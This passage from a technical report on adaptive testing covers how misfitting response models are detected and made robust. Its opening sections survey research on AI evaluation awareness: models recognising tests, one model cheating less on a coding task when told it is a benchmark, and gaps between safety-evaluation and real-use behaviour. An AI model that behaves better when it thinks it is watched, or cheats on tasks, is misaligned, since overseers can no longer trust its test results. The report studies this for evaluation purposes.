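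*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues in which people and their simulated twins reacted by similar amounts when conditions changed, so a simulator could still be useful for comparing conditions even if its absolute rates are wrong. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) considers simulated users good enough to suggest possible failures but not accurate enough to estimate the size of an effect. It also urges caution in safety testing, because the simulated users often followed security advice more strictly than people do.

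### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify records of the model's work as tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment. The model can therefore tell conventional tests from real use when asked, but these figures don't show whether it behaves differently as a result.

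Some AI systems change their behavior more than others when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports a test on a programming task where cheating was possible. Telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The test covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

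An AI system's failure rate can be higher in tests than in real use, so test results don't reliably give a lower limit on how often it fails. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. The gap between evaluations and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

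*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that detecting a test is different from acting on it. According to an AI judge, 35 open models complied with an average of 18.0% of harmful requests in their original wording. The rate was 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when it said the situation was real, so the models were reacting to more than whether they thought they were being tested. Across the whole study, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was significant.

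If the system behaves differently under test, reweighting the results of an adaptive search cannot fix the error. Weights correct for how often the search visits each category, but not for a wrong failure rate within a category. The search also uses those rates to choose which category to probe next, so it may steer away from one in which the system fails in real use but behaves well whenever the probe looks like a test.

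Kaur's formula shows how recognition can weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe reference systems and 10% of safe ones, but the target, if unsafe, recognises half of all campaigns and then behaves like a safe system. The campaign's chance of finding a failure in an unsafe target is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. This reduces the evidence from a clean result from 3.17 bits to 0.85. After a clean result, someone who started with even odds should still think there is a 36% chance that the target is unsafe, rather than the 10% implied by the reference figures.

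Developers rarely publish the numbers needed for this calculation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The report gives little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

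More realistic tests can make an AI system less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but realism is hard to achieve for agents that edit files or use online services. Williams and colleagues used an AI model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions. When the simulator had no extra information, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of the services.

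## How can a questioner find out that its model of the respondent is wrong?

A questioner can check its response model by comparing the model's predictions with the respondent's answers. Adaptive selection weakens this check because it favours questions whose answers the model can't predict. If the model gives the respondent a 50% chance of answering correctly, neither a right answer nor a wrong one counts against the model.

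### Why adaptive answers hide a bad fit

An exam candidate who tosses a coin for every answer can match the model's predictions perfectly. If the program always finds a question with a predicted success rate of 50%, its model gives every possible sequence of 30 answers the same probability, and the coin produces every sequence equally often.

Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, concluded that the usual analysis of fit cannot be used when questions have a 50% success rate, and proposed comparing the overall share of right answers with the expected share. If the questions' difficulty was on average 0.4 units below the candidate's estimated ability when they were asked, the Rasch model predicts about 60% right answers. In a test of 30 questions, chance typically moves that share by nine percentage points, so only a large gap is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

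Checking the questions is difficult for another reason. Some standard statistics group people by total score, but in an adaptive exam a strong and a weak candidate can both get half of their questions right. Other statistics group people by estimated ability. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, they have the form

$$X^2=\sum_k \frac{n_k\,(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k(1-E_k)}$$

where n is the number of people at ability level k, O the share of them who answered correctly and E the share the model predicts.

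Wang, Jiao and Xiang (2013), in *The Effect of Nonignorable Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Test*, simulated 10,000 people answering questions that allow partial credit. When each person answered 20 questions from a bank of 100, the researchers could compute a statistic of this kind for only 53 questions, because too few people at some ability levels had seen the rest. With 40 questions per person, they could compute it for 77. The statistic produced no more false alarms than in a fixed test. But all the simulated answers followed the model, so the study does not show how often the statistic would detect a bad question.

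Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, simulated ten adaptive exams with 1,200 candidates each and gave eight questions in each exam a wrong answer key. They flagged a question if at most 20% of candidates got it right, it looked at least 1.5 units harder than its recorded difficulty, and its estimated ceiling was 40% or lower. This caught 68 of the 80 wrong keys, with no false alarms in 14,640 cases.

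Seven of the twelve misses involved the same question, the hardest of the eight. A wrong answer key turns a success rate of 90% into 10% but leaves a rate of 50% unchanged. For the measured rate to fall to 20%, the true rate must be about 80% among the people who receive the question. The rule would therefore find few errors in an exam that matched every question closely to the candidate's ability.

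### Questions that are harder for one group

To find questions that are unfair to a group, testers compare people of equal ability from different groups. In an adaptive exam, people with the same final estimate may have received a question at very different stages, when their provisional estimates were far apart. Kaptur, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection*, correct for this with a two-level model. They sort the people who received a question into narrow bands j according to their provisional estimate just before it, and fit

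$$\log\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}=(\delta_0+U_{0j})+(\delta_1+U_{1j})\,g+\delta_2\,n_j$$

Here π is the chance of a right answer, g is 1 for members of the group being studied and 0 for everyone else, and n is the number of people in the band. The U terms let the success rate and the gap between the groups vary by band. If δ₁ differs significantly from zero, the question is suspect.

In simulated exams without any group differences, the two-level model wrongly flagged 3.9% to 4.5% of questions and three simpler models 4.6% to 5.4%, so all were close to the intended 5%. Kaptur and colleagues then made 20% of the questions differ between the groups by 0.4 units of difficulty. The table compares the two-level model with ordinary logistic regression, when the exam used maximum-likelihood estimates:

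| Test length, exposure limit | False alarms, two-level | Faulty questions found, two-level | False alarms, ordinary | Faulty questions found, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 questions, 33% | 36% | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| 25 questions, 20% | 26% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 35 questions, 33% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| 35 questions, 20% | 12% | 23% | 13% | 25% |

These figures show little difference, although Kaptur and colleagues consider their model the best of those they tested. In two of the four rows, both methods flagged sound questions more often than faulty ones. The exact percentages are unreliable because each figure covers only 2 to 18 questions. Few questions were usable in every repetition.

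Comparing people with equal estimates cannot reveal a difference that affects every question equally. If every question is half a unit harder for one group, its members' estimates come out half a unit too low, so the groups appear to perform equally well at any given estimate.

### Unusual respondents

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable one person's answers are under the model. A common one is l_z, which van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, examined in simulated adaptive exams. For right and wrong answers (u = 1 or 0) with predicted success rates P, it is

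$$l_z=\frac{l-\mathbb{E}(l)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(l)}},\qquad l=\sum_k\big[u_k\log P_k+(1-u_k)\log(1-P_k)\big]$$

A large negative l_z indicates a poor fit. Someone who misses four of ten questions with a predicted success rate of 90% has an l_z of −3.2. If the predicted rate is 50%, l is the same whatever the person answers, so its variance is zero. A question adds P(1 − P)[log(P/(1 − P))]² to the variance, which is 0.43 at 90% but only 0.04 at 60%. The statistic therefore depends mostly on questions far from the person's level, and an adaptive exam includes few of those.

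Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) point out in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that, even when the model is right, such statistics do not follow a standard normal distribution in practice, because tests have a limited number of questions and testers have to estimate ability. Testers usually assume that they do. In van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer's simulations, which used questions with partial credit, the distribution was nevertheless close to normal.

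Cumulative-sum charts, which come from industrial quality control, also take account of the order of the answers. After each question k in a test of N questions, the program updates two running totals that start at zero:

$$C^+_k=\max\!\big(0,\,C^+_{k-1}+T_k\big),\qquad C^-_k=\min\!\big(0,\,C^-_{k-1}+T_k\big),\qquad T_k=\frac{u_k-P_k}{N}$$

A run of unexpected right answers pushes C⁺ up, and a run of unexpected wrong answers pushes C⁻ down. The program raises an alarm when either total crosses a limit. Testers find these limits by simulating people who follow the model. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found that the same limits work at all ability levels.

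Two people who each get 15 of 30 questions right have the same l if every question had a predicted success rate of 50%. If one of them alternates between right and wrong answers, neither total ever moves more than 0.017 from zero. If the other gets the first 15 right and the last 15 wrong, perhaps because of exhaustion, the totals reach 0.25 and −0.25.

Wan and Keller's *Using CUSUM to Detect Aberrance* reports that Bradlow, Weiss and Cho first applied CUSUM charts to adaptive tests in 1998, to look for slow starts, fatigue, gaps in expertise and general lack of fit. *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing* includes a related method that checks for an abrupt change in performance partway through the test.

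Charts can miss a problem that lasts for the whole test, because the ability estimate adjusts to it. A candidate who has memorised leaked questions gets more answers right than predicted only until the estimate catches up. If the rise is gradual, both totals may stay within their limits.

### Checking predictions

A posterior predictive check asks whether the fitted model could have produced answers like the real ones. For an adaptive test, it works like this:

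1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Run the whole test on a simulated respondent with that value, including the selection of questions, because the real answers influenced which questions came next.
3. Compute a summary of the simulated answers, such as the longest run of mistakes.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulated summaries at least as extreme as the real one.

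If S is the summary, y the real answers and y_sim the simulated ones, that share estimates

$$p=\Pr\big(S(y_{\text{sim}})\ge S(y)\,\big|\,y\big)$$

A very small p suggests that the model is wrong in a way that affects the chosen summary. The check is lenient because it reuses the answers that produced the posterior. It also covers only the kinds of question the program asks, so the straight line fitted to the parabola at x = 1 would pass.

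In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) avoid using the same answers both to fit the model and to check it. They ran two adaptive experiments with trivia questions on 200 people, and their program recorded the predicted chance of a right answer before each reply. Halfway through, they sorted the predictions into eight equal ranges and compared the average prediction in each range with the share of right answers. If the model is well calibrated, people answer correctly about 20% of the time when it predicts a 20% chance.

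The predictions matched the answers well. In the first experiment, which measured ability, they were slightly underconfident, and Gautheron and colleagues suggest that a model with higher discrimination might fit better. The match was slightly worse in the second, which was designed to find questions that distinguish graduates from other people. They suspect the cause was unsuitable priors or the assumption that a question's success rate among graduates is independent of its success rate among others. They did not test a model they knew to be wrong, so the experiments show that live checks are practical but don't measure how many errors such checks catch.

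When a questioner compares the predicted share of correct answers with the observed share, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model predicts that everyone has a 50% chance of answering correctly, but half of the people have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance, the observed share will still be about 50%.

### Comparing rival models

A tester who suspects a particular error can run a second response model alongside the first. Each answer y to a question x changes the evidence by the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions:

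$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{answers}\,|\,M_1)}{\Pr(\text{answers}\,|\,M_2)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p_1(y_t\,|\,x_t,\text{history})}{p_2(y_t\,|\,x_t,\text{history})}$$

This works only if the program asks questions for which the models make different predictions. The two curves in the Palamedes example, one with lapses and one without, differ by less than a percentage point at stimulus level 0. If the curve without lapses is correct, favouring it by 20 to 1 would take more than 20,000 trials at that level on average. At level 4, where the gap is much wider, about 70 trials would be enough.

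*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used rival models to find wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, with 114 AI models as respondents. It fitted two curves to each question, one assuming that a sufficiently strong respondent always gives the official answer and the other assuming that it never does. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is suspect. Of the 200 most suspect answers, 95% were wrong according to reference labels that an AI model assigned after comparing the judgments of several others.

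These were fixed benchmarks, so weak and strong models answered the same questions. An adaptive test would give each question mostly to models of similar ability, which would make it harder to see whether success rises or falls with ability.

Models of human preferences can differ in how many kinds of people they assume. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a comparison of two such models by Dumoulin and colleagues. One model assumes a single person who likes short and long texts but not medium-length ones. The other assumes two people, one who likes short texts and one who likes long texts. Language models trained under these two assumptions behave very differently. Both assumptions can predict an even split between short and long texts, so questions about only those extremes could not show which is right.

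Comparing rival models shows which one predicts better, but both may be poor. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a model without a rival. It compares the ordinary posterior with one designed for good predictions, which can stay spread over several parameter values if no single value predicts well. If the model is wrong, the ordinary posterior still narrows to a single value with more data, while the other stays wide. A gap between the two therefore suggests that the model is wrong, although the gap is harder to detect when the model has many parameters. The method was not designed for adaptive questioning. If all the questions in the parabola example were at x = 1, both posteriors would narrow and no gap would appear.

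In reward learning, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* proposed that a robot estimate how well any of its candidate rewards explains a person's behaviour, and learn less from behaviour that none of them explains. This method would not have helped the program that mistook a passenger's dislike of harsh braking for a dislike of speed, because its wrong weight explained every answer.

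### Random check questions

All these methods work better if some of the questions are ones an adaptive program would not have chosen. Catch trials in perception experiments serve this purpose, but they cover only very easy stimuli. A broader check draws questions from the target distribution:

1. Choose the check questions at random, whatever the current estimate, and mix them in with the adaptive ones.
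2. Estimate the parameters from the adaptive answers alone.
3. Use the final posterior to predict the answers to the check questions.
4. Count the surprises, meaning answers that the model considered unlikely, and compare the count with the number expected.

Setting the check answers aside matters because the model would otherwise adjust to the very answers meant to test it.

If the model gives each of 50 check questions a 5% chance of a surprise, the expected number is 2.5. An alarm at six or more sounds falsely 4% of the time, and catches a true surprise rate of 15% about 78% of the time. The table shows how often the alarm sounds with other numbers of checks:

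| True surprise rate | 20 checks, alarm at 4 | 50 checks, alarm at 6 | 100 checks, alarm at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the model is right) | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% | 38% | 55% |
| 15% | 35% | 78% | 94% |
| 20% | 59% | 95% | More than 99% |

Fifty checks are too many for a 30-question exam. The tester could instead give 50 people one check each, but that would measure how well the model fits people in general, not any one of them.

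Some errors also need fewer checks than others. In the four-cluster example, a single answer from the missed cluster would expose the mistake, and 50 random checks would include at least one such answer 95% of the time. However, counting surprises does not reveal errors that offset each other. If half of the checks have a true surprise rate of 0% and half have 10%, the overall rate is 5%, the same as if the model were right.

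### What an alarm cannot tell

When testers check many people, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10,000 people each answer 50 check questions, and 200 of them have a true surprise rate of 15% while the other 9,800 have a rate of 5%. The alarm would sound for about 156 of the 200 and about 370 of the 9,800, so only about three in ten alarms would be genuine.

Even when an alarm is genuine, six surprising answers could come from a careless person, faulty questions or a wrong model. More data can help distinguish these causes. Most people will give surprising answers to a faulty question. A careless person will often answer differently when asked again, while someone the model misdescribes will tend to repeat the surprising answer. (Asking again does not help when the respondent is an AI model that runs without randomness, because it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.) If many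 people's surprising answers are concentrated on one kind of question, the model is probably wrong about that kind.

Testers may also need evidence from outside the test. *Detection of aberrant item score patterns in a computerized personality test* (2010) used a cumulative-sum chart to check the item scores of 428 people who took an adaptive personality test for career development. Combining the chart with interviews and other personality measures showed that similar scores could mean different things for different people. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It might have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but it was impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

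Detecting that a model is wrong also does not show how much the error matters. Zhao and Hambleton (2017), in *Practical Consequences of Item Response Theory Model Misfit*, cite studies of fixed tests in which detectable misfit had little practical effect. But in their own example from a state exam, using a poorly fitting model instead of a well-fitting one changed scores by up to two points and reversed the pass/fail results of up to about 1,000 candidates (2%).

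## Which ways of choosing questions hold up when the model is wrong?

A tester who suspects that the response model is wrong may not have a better one. Several methods are meant to limit the damage in that case by changing how questions are chosen, how answers are interpreted, or both.

### Mixing in random questions

The simplest remedy is to choose a fixed share of the questions at random. Each time, the program draws a question from the target distribution with a probability of, say, 20%, and otherwise asks the most informative one. This lets it ask about regions that it would otherwise never ask about.

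In the example where the truth is a parabola and the model is a straight line, a small random share does little for the estimate. The last column shows the price if the straight line had been right after all, as the extra questions needed to match the precision of a fully adaptive test:

| Share of random questions | Slope | Mean squared error | Extra questions if the line is right |
|---|---|---|---|
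| 0% | 1.00 | 0.033 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.030 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.024 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.014 | 150% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.0125 | 200% |

Random questions can also reveal an error without correcting it. In the example with four clusters, the program had drawn its line between the third and fourth clusters and never asked about the second. Suppose 20 of its 200 questions are random and the other 180 are split equally between the two clusters next to the line. There is a 71% chance that at least one question comes from the missed cluster. But the best line would misclassify the third cluster, where the program has about 91 answers. If the program simply counts errors, it finds one or two with the current line and about 91 with the best one, so it keeps the current line.

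### Weighting the answers

Importance weighting solves this problem by changing how much each answer counts. Each answer's weight is its question's share of the target distribution divided by the probability that the program asks that question. In the cluster example, an answer from the missed cluster gets a weight of 10 and one from the third cluster gets a weight of 0.066. The current line then has a weighted error of about 12 and the better line has one of about 6, so the program moves the line.

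Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out such weights for programs that pick from a fixed bank and never repeat a question. They derived two unbiased estimates of a model's average error over the whole bank. The second, which varies less from run to run, gives the m-th answer the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

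where N is the size of the bank, M the number of questions asked and q_m the probability with which the program picked this question from those left. Suppose a program asks 100 questions from a bank of 1,000. If it picked the first with a probability of 5%, fifty times the rate of a random draw, the answer gets a weight of 0.12. If the probability was 0.01%, the weight is 9.1. Once the program has asked every question in the bank, all weights equal one.

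Weighting can't correct for questions that had no chance of being asked, because there are no answers to weight. It therefore doesn't work with the standard adaptive program, which always asks its top-ranked question. Drawing some questions at random from the target distribution fixes this. If 20% are drawn this way, every question has at least a fifth of its target frequency, so no weight exceeds five.

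Giving a kind of question a very small chance of being asked is almost as bad as giving it none. If a kind of question makes up 5% of the target distribution but only 0.1% of the program's questions, each answer to a question of that kind has a weight of 50. In a test of 100 questions, there is a 90% chance that none of this kind appears. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but the estimate from any single test is likely to be well off.

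Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a program fits the straight-line model using a bank of ten questions, x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which are equally common in the target distribution. It asks half its questions at random and half at x = 1. The weighted estimate converges to the best slope for this bank, 0.79. But if the line is right, the program needs four times as many answers for the same precision as one that asks only x = 1, and about 50% more than one that asks only at random. A tester starting from scratch would do better to ask at random here. Weighting is more useful for answers already collected adaptively, provided the probability of choosing each question was recorded.

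Removing this bias does not always improve a model either. Large neural networks tend to overfit, which makes their error on the training answers look too small. Adaptive selection favours difficult cases, which makes the error look too large. These two biases partly cancel, so removing only one may not improve the model. According to *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), Farquhar and colleagues gave this explanation for why their correction did not help such networks.

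### Planning for several models

A tester who can name the likely alternative models can choose questions that work reasonably well under all of them. Mao and Kessels (2026) did this in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, for surveys in which people choose between two healthcare options. The simple model adds up separate effects for each attribute, such as the severity of an illness and the patient's age. A richer model also includes interactions between attributes, such as a migraine's severity and its duration.

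Mao and Kessels score a set of questions by the information it provides under each model, measured by the determinant of the information matrix **M**, and divide by the number of parameters m so that the larger model does not dominate:

$$D_{\text{robust}}=\frac{\log|\mathbf{M}_{\text{simple}}|}{m_{\text{simple}}}+\frac{\log|\mathbf{M}_{\text{rich}}|}{m_{\text{rich}}}$$

A search algorithm then changes the questions step by step to raise the score, sometimes accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The best questions differ between the two models. To estimate interactions, a survey has to hold an attribute constant in some questions while other attributes vary. In a plan for the rich model alone, 15 of 24 questions held the first attribute constant.

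The table shows the efficiency of three plans in ten simulated settings. The best plan for each setting scores 100%, and the ranges cover different sizes of interaction.

| True preferences | Plan for the simple model | Plan for the rich model | Plan for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Attributes 1 and 2 interact | 90–91% | 89–90% | 96–98% |
| Attributes 1 and 4 interact | 80–83% | 91–93% | 96–97% |
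| Both interactions | 74–76% | 90–92% | 94–95% |

Planning for both interactions requires about 2% more respondents if the simple model is right, while planning only for the simple model requires about 35% more if both interactions exist.

Mao and Kessels also revisited a real survey about which treatments the public would prioritise. Its designers had planned for 12 interaction parameters, but only six remained after the analysis. In simulations based on the final results, with 300 respondents, the squared error was 0.037 for the plan for both models, 0.071 for the plan for the simple model, and 0.036 for a plan made with full knowledge of the true model.

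These surveys are fixed, not adaptive. The robust plan had also allowed for every interaction in the simulations, so the results are little evidence about interactions that nobody thought of. The plan also helps only if someone analyses the answers with the right model. For the parabola, the best plan for a straight line and a quadratic together puts 69% of the questions at x = 1 and 31% at about x = 0.55. Fitting only the line to those answers still gives a slope of 0.95, but the answers at 0.55 lie well below the line, which shows that the quadratic is needed.

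### A more tolerant reading of the answers

Generalised Bayesian design changes Bayes' rule itself. Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a parameter value fits an answer:

$$\pi(\theta\,|\,x,y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_\theta(x,y)}$$

The learning rate ω sets how much the program learns from each answer. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ω = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and ω = 0.5 gives each answer half as much weight. In the hearing test, a "yes" to the 30 dB tone would then raise the probability of the lower threshold from 50% to 75%, instead of to 90% with ω = 1.

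Another loss limits the effect of outliers by giving an answer less weight the further it lies from the current prediction. With a tolerance c, an answer that misses by c counts half as much as one that matches the prediction, and one that misses by 3c counts a tenth as much. The program starts with a wide tolerance and narrows it during the test, because its early predictions are unreliable.

The program uses the same loss to choose questions. It scores each question by averaging the information from each possible answer, giving little weight to answers it would treat as unreliable.

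Barlas and colleagues also tested the tolerant update with standard questions and with random ones, which helps separate the effect of the update from the effect of the questions. In the first two tasks below, the error is the distance between the predicted and the real distribution of answers. In the third, where a simulated person rates one basket of goods against another, the error is the typical prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1.

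| Task and answers | Standard method | Tolerant reading, standard questions | Tolerant reading, random questions | Tolerant reading and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects, model right | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Locating objects, 30% of answers corrupted | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Drug absorption, model right | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Drug absorption, 50% corrupted | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
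| Preferences, model right | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.139 |
| Preferences, 40% corrupted | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.150 |

With corrupted answers, the tolerant reading alone accounted for about 80% of the improvement in the first two tasks. In the preference task it accounted for only 30%, and random questions did about as well as tolerantly chosen ones, which suggests that the standard questions were a large part of the problem.

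When the model was right, the tolerant method did no worse than the standard one in the preference task but tripled the error in the drug task, where each simulated test had only five answers and the program learned slowly from them. The method's benefit also depended on how success was measured. With corrupted answers in the drug task, the typical gap between simulated predictions and real answers was 1.9 with the standard method and 3.0 with the tolerant one. Wide predictions increase this gap even when their centre is right. The tolerant method therefore mainly improved how well the program's predictions reflected its uncertainty, much as in Sloman and colleagues' simulations that assumed more noise.

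Barlas and colleagues chose a different learning rate for each task and know of few methods for setting it before any data exist. The computation for ten questions about preferences took more than two hours with either the standard or the tolerant method, so an interview with a real person would need a faster approximation.

### Planning for the worst nearby model

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of questions as a game against an opponent. For each question the program considers, the opponent replaces the response model with whichever model makes that question least informative, within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. The program asks the question that is most informative in this worst case.

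The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which falls as the opponent gets more freedom. After each answer, the program raises the likelihood to the power α, so α plays the same role as ω in the hearing example. When α is close to 1, the value of a question is approximately

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\,|\,x,y)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

The second term penalises questions whose information varies a lot from one answer to the next. If two questions have the same expected gain, the program chooses the one whose information varies less.

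The paper tested this on two simulated problems in which the model assumed the wrong amount or shape of noise. In the first, the program fitted a straight line to answers with more extreme values than it assumed. The robust method reduced the error only from 0.257 to 0.247. In the second, the experimenter assigned 100 people to version A or B to estimate each version's success rate, and the real success counts varied more than the model allowed. With α near 0.1, the robust method reduced the error from 0.106 to about 0.071. With α at 0.011, the method was too cautious, and the error was 0.120, higher than without it.

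For values of α up to about 0.15, the robust plan gave all 100 people version B. It therefore collected no data on A and relied on the prior, which was safe only because the simulation drew A's success rate from the same prior. Barlas and colleagues' method split the people between the two versions at every setting, and its error was only slightly higher. The paper acknowledges that planning for the worst case can be too conservative.

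When the model is right and the prior is flat, a hundred answers with α at 0.115 give a posterior as wide as 11 or 12 answers would under ordinary Bayes. A test that stops at a fixed posterior spread would then need nearly nine times as many questions.

### Scoring questions for more than information

Tang and colleagues keep ordinary Bayesian updating and change only the score that ranks the questions. The score multiplies expected information gain by two factors:

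$$\text{score}(x)=\mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{x\},g)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,g)}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(|\hat f(x)-f_{\text{rival}}(x)|-\tau)/\kappa}}$$

The first factor is higher for more representative questions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far the questions asked so far, h, differ from the target distribution, g. Suppose question A is expected to yield 0.5 bits but would increase the MMD by 10%, while question B is expected to yield 0.4 bits and would reduce it by 20%. With λ at 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and B scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so B is chosen.

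The second factor favors questions likely to make the estimation error offset the model's misfit. Calculating this exactly would require knowing the truth, so the program trains a second predictor that must fit the answers so far while differing from the current predictions f̂ by at least τ. Questions on which the two predictors differ strongly get a higher score. In the straight-line simulations, the second predictor worked about as well as the true best-fitting line would have.

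Tang and colleagues tested the rule on curves of the wrong shape, where it had the lowest error in the three tasks described earlier. With the right model, it lost little accuracy, and in two of the three tasks it reduced the error faster than random questions did. But the wrong settings can cancel the benefit. With λ at 0.25, the rule did worse than random questions in the drug task and when fitting a straight line to a cubic. With λ at 1, it did worse than random questions at locating objects. There is no automatic way to choose λ and τ yet, and a tester with a wrong model has little to tune them on.

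### Changing the questions, the reading or both

| Method | Changes the questions | Changes the reading | Kind of error in its tests or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | Yes | No | Wrong curve, missed cluster |
| Importance weighting | No, but needs some randomness | Yes | Wrong curve, missed cluster |
| Several models | Yes | Only if the analyst compares the models | Interactions named in advance |
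| Generalised Bayesian design | Yes | Yes | Corrupted answers, wrong noise |
| Maximin design | Yes | Yes | Wrong noise |
| Tang and colleagues' rule | Yes | No | Wrong curve |

The methods from earlier sections can be grouped the same way. Exposure control changes only which questions are asked. Assuming more noise in the answers mainly affects how they are interpreted. The psi-marginal method changes both the questions and the interpretation.

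A method that changes only the choice of questions still interprets bad answers in the usual way. When Barlas and colleagues ran Tang and colleagues' rule on the drug task with corrupted answers, the rule's distance from the real distribution was 1.35, compared with 0.52 for the standard method. Its simulated predictions were the closest to the real answers of any method, so its problem was mostly overconfidence. A method that changes only how answers are interpreted still has no answers from regions the program never asked about.

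### Missing features and changing respondents

The main objection to the robust Bayesian methods is that they protect against small departures from the model, while many of the errors in this report are large. Barlas and colleagues state that they did not test a model with the wrong functional form. The parabola example has this kind of error. With a single slope to estimate, the maximin rule still selects only x = 1. After 100 questions with noise of 0.1 and α at 0.1, the posterior is about three times as wide as usual but still centred on 1.0, so the best-fitting slope, 0.75, is almost eight standard deviations away.

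A missing feature can be just as hard to detect. The program that mistook a passenger's dislike of harsh braking for a dislike of speed predicted every answer correctly, so there would be no outliers for a tolerant loss to discount. A larger safety margin in the maximin method would not solve the problem either, because the worst-case value of every question shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. On an empty motorway, the program predicts a 27% chance of a choice whose true chance is 73%, a divergence of 0.46. A respondent who slips on 3% of easy questions instead of an assumed 1% causes a divergence of only 0.013. To cover the missing feature, the method would have to allow for models about 35 times as far away.

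Tolerance can even do harm when the respondent changes. If a listener's threshold rises halfway through a test, the new answers look like outliers, and the program gives them less weight when it should be using them to update its estimate. Barlas and colleagues saw a similar problem when a respondent's true parameters were far from the prior. With an earlier way of setting the tolerance, the program treated good answers as outliers. Its error was 0.94, compared with 0.13 for ordinary Bayes, even though the response model was right.

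One option is to use a more flexible model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* cites work that adds a Gaussian process to the response model, so that the program can estimate how the original model is wrong. If the respondent changes over time, the model can let the threshold drift, as Doll and colleagues did.

A more flexible model needs more questions. For the parabola, a quadratic model with its own best questions eventually predicts perfectly. If the truth is a straight line, though, the quadratic needs four times as many questions as the straight-line model to predict equally well on average. When the truth is curved, the quadratic overtakes the straight-line model after 30 questions at a noise level of 1, and is ahead from the start at a level of 0.1. Mao and Kessels recommend spreading the extra questions over several groups of respondents, so that nobody has to answer too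 many.

A flexible model can still only use the features it receives. A Gaussian process given a ride's speed but not how hard it brakes would make the same mistake about the passenger as the linear model did. Someone has to record the missing feature first, and Park and Collins's results suggest that listing too many features is safer than listing too few.
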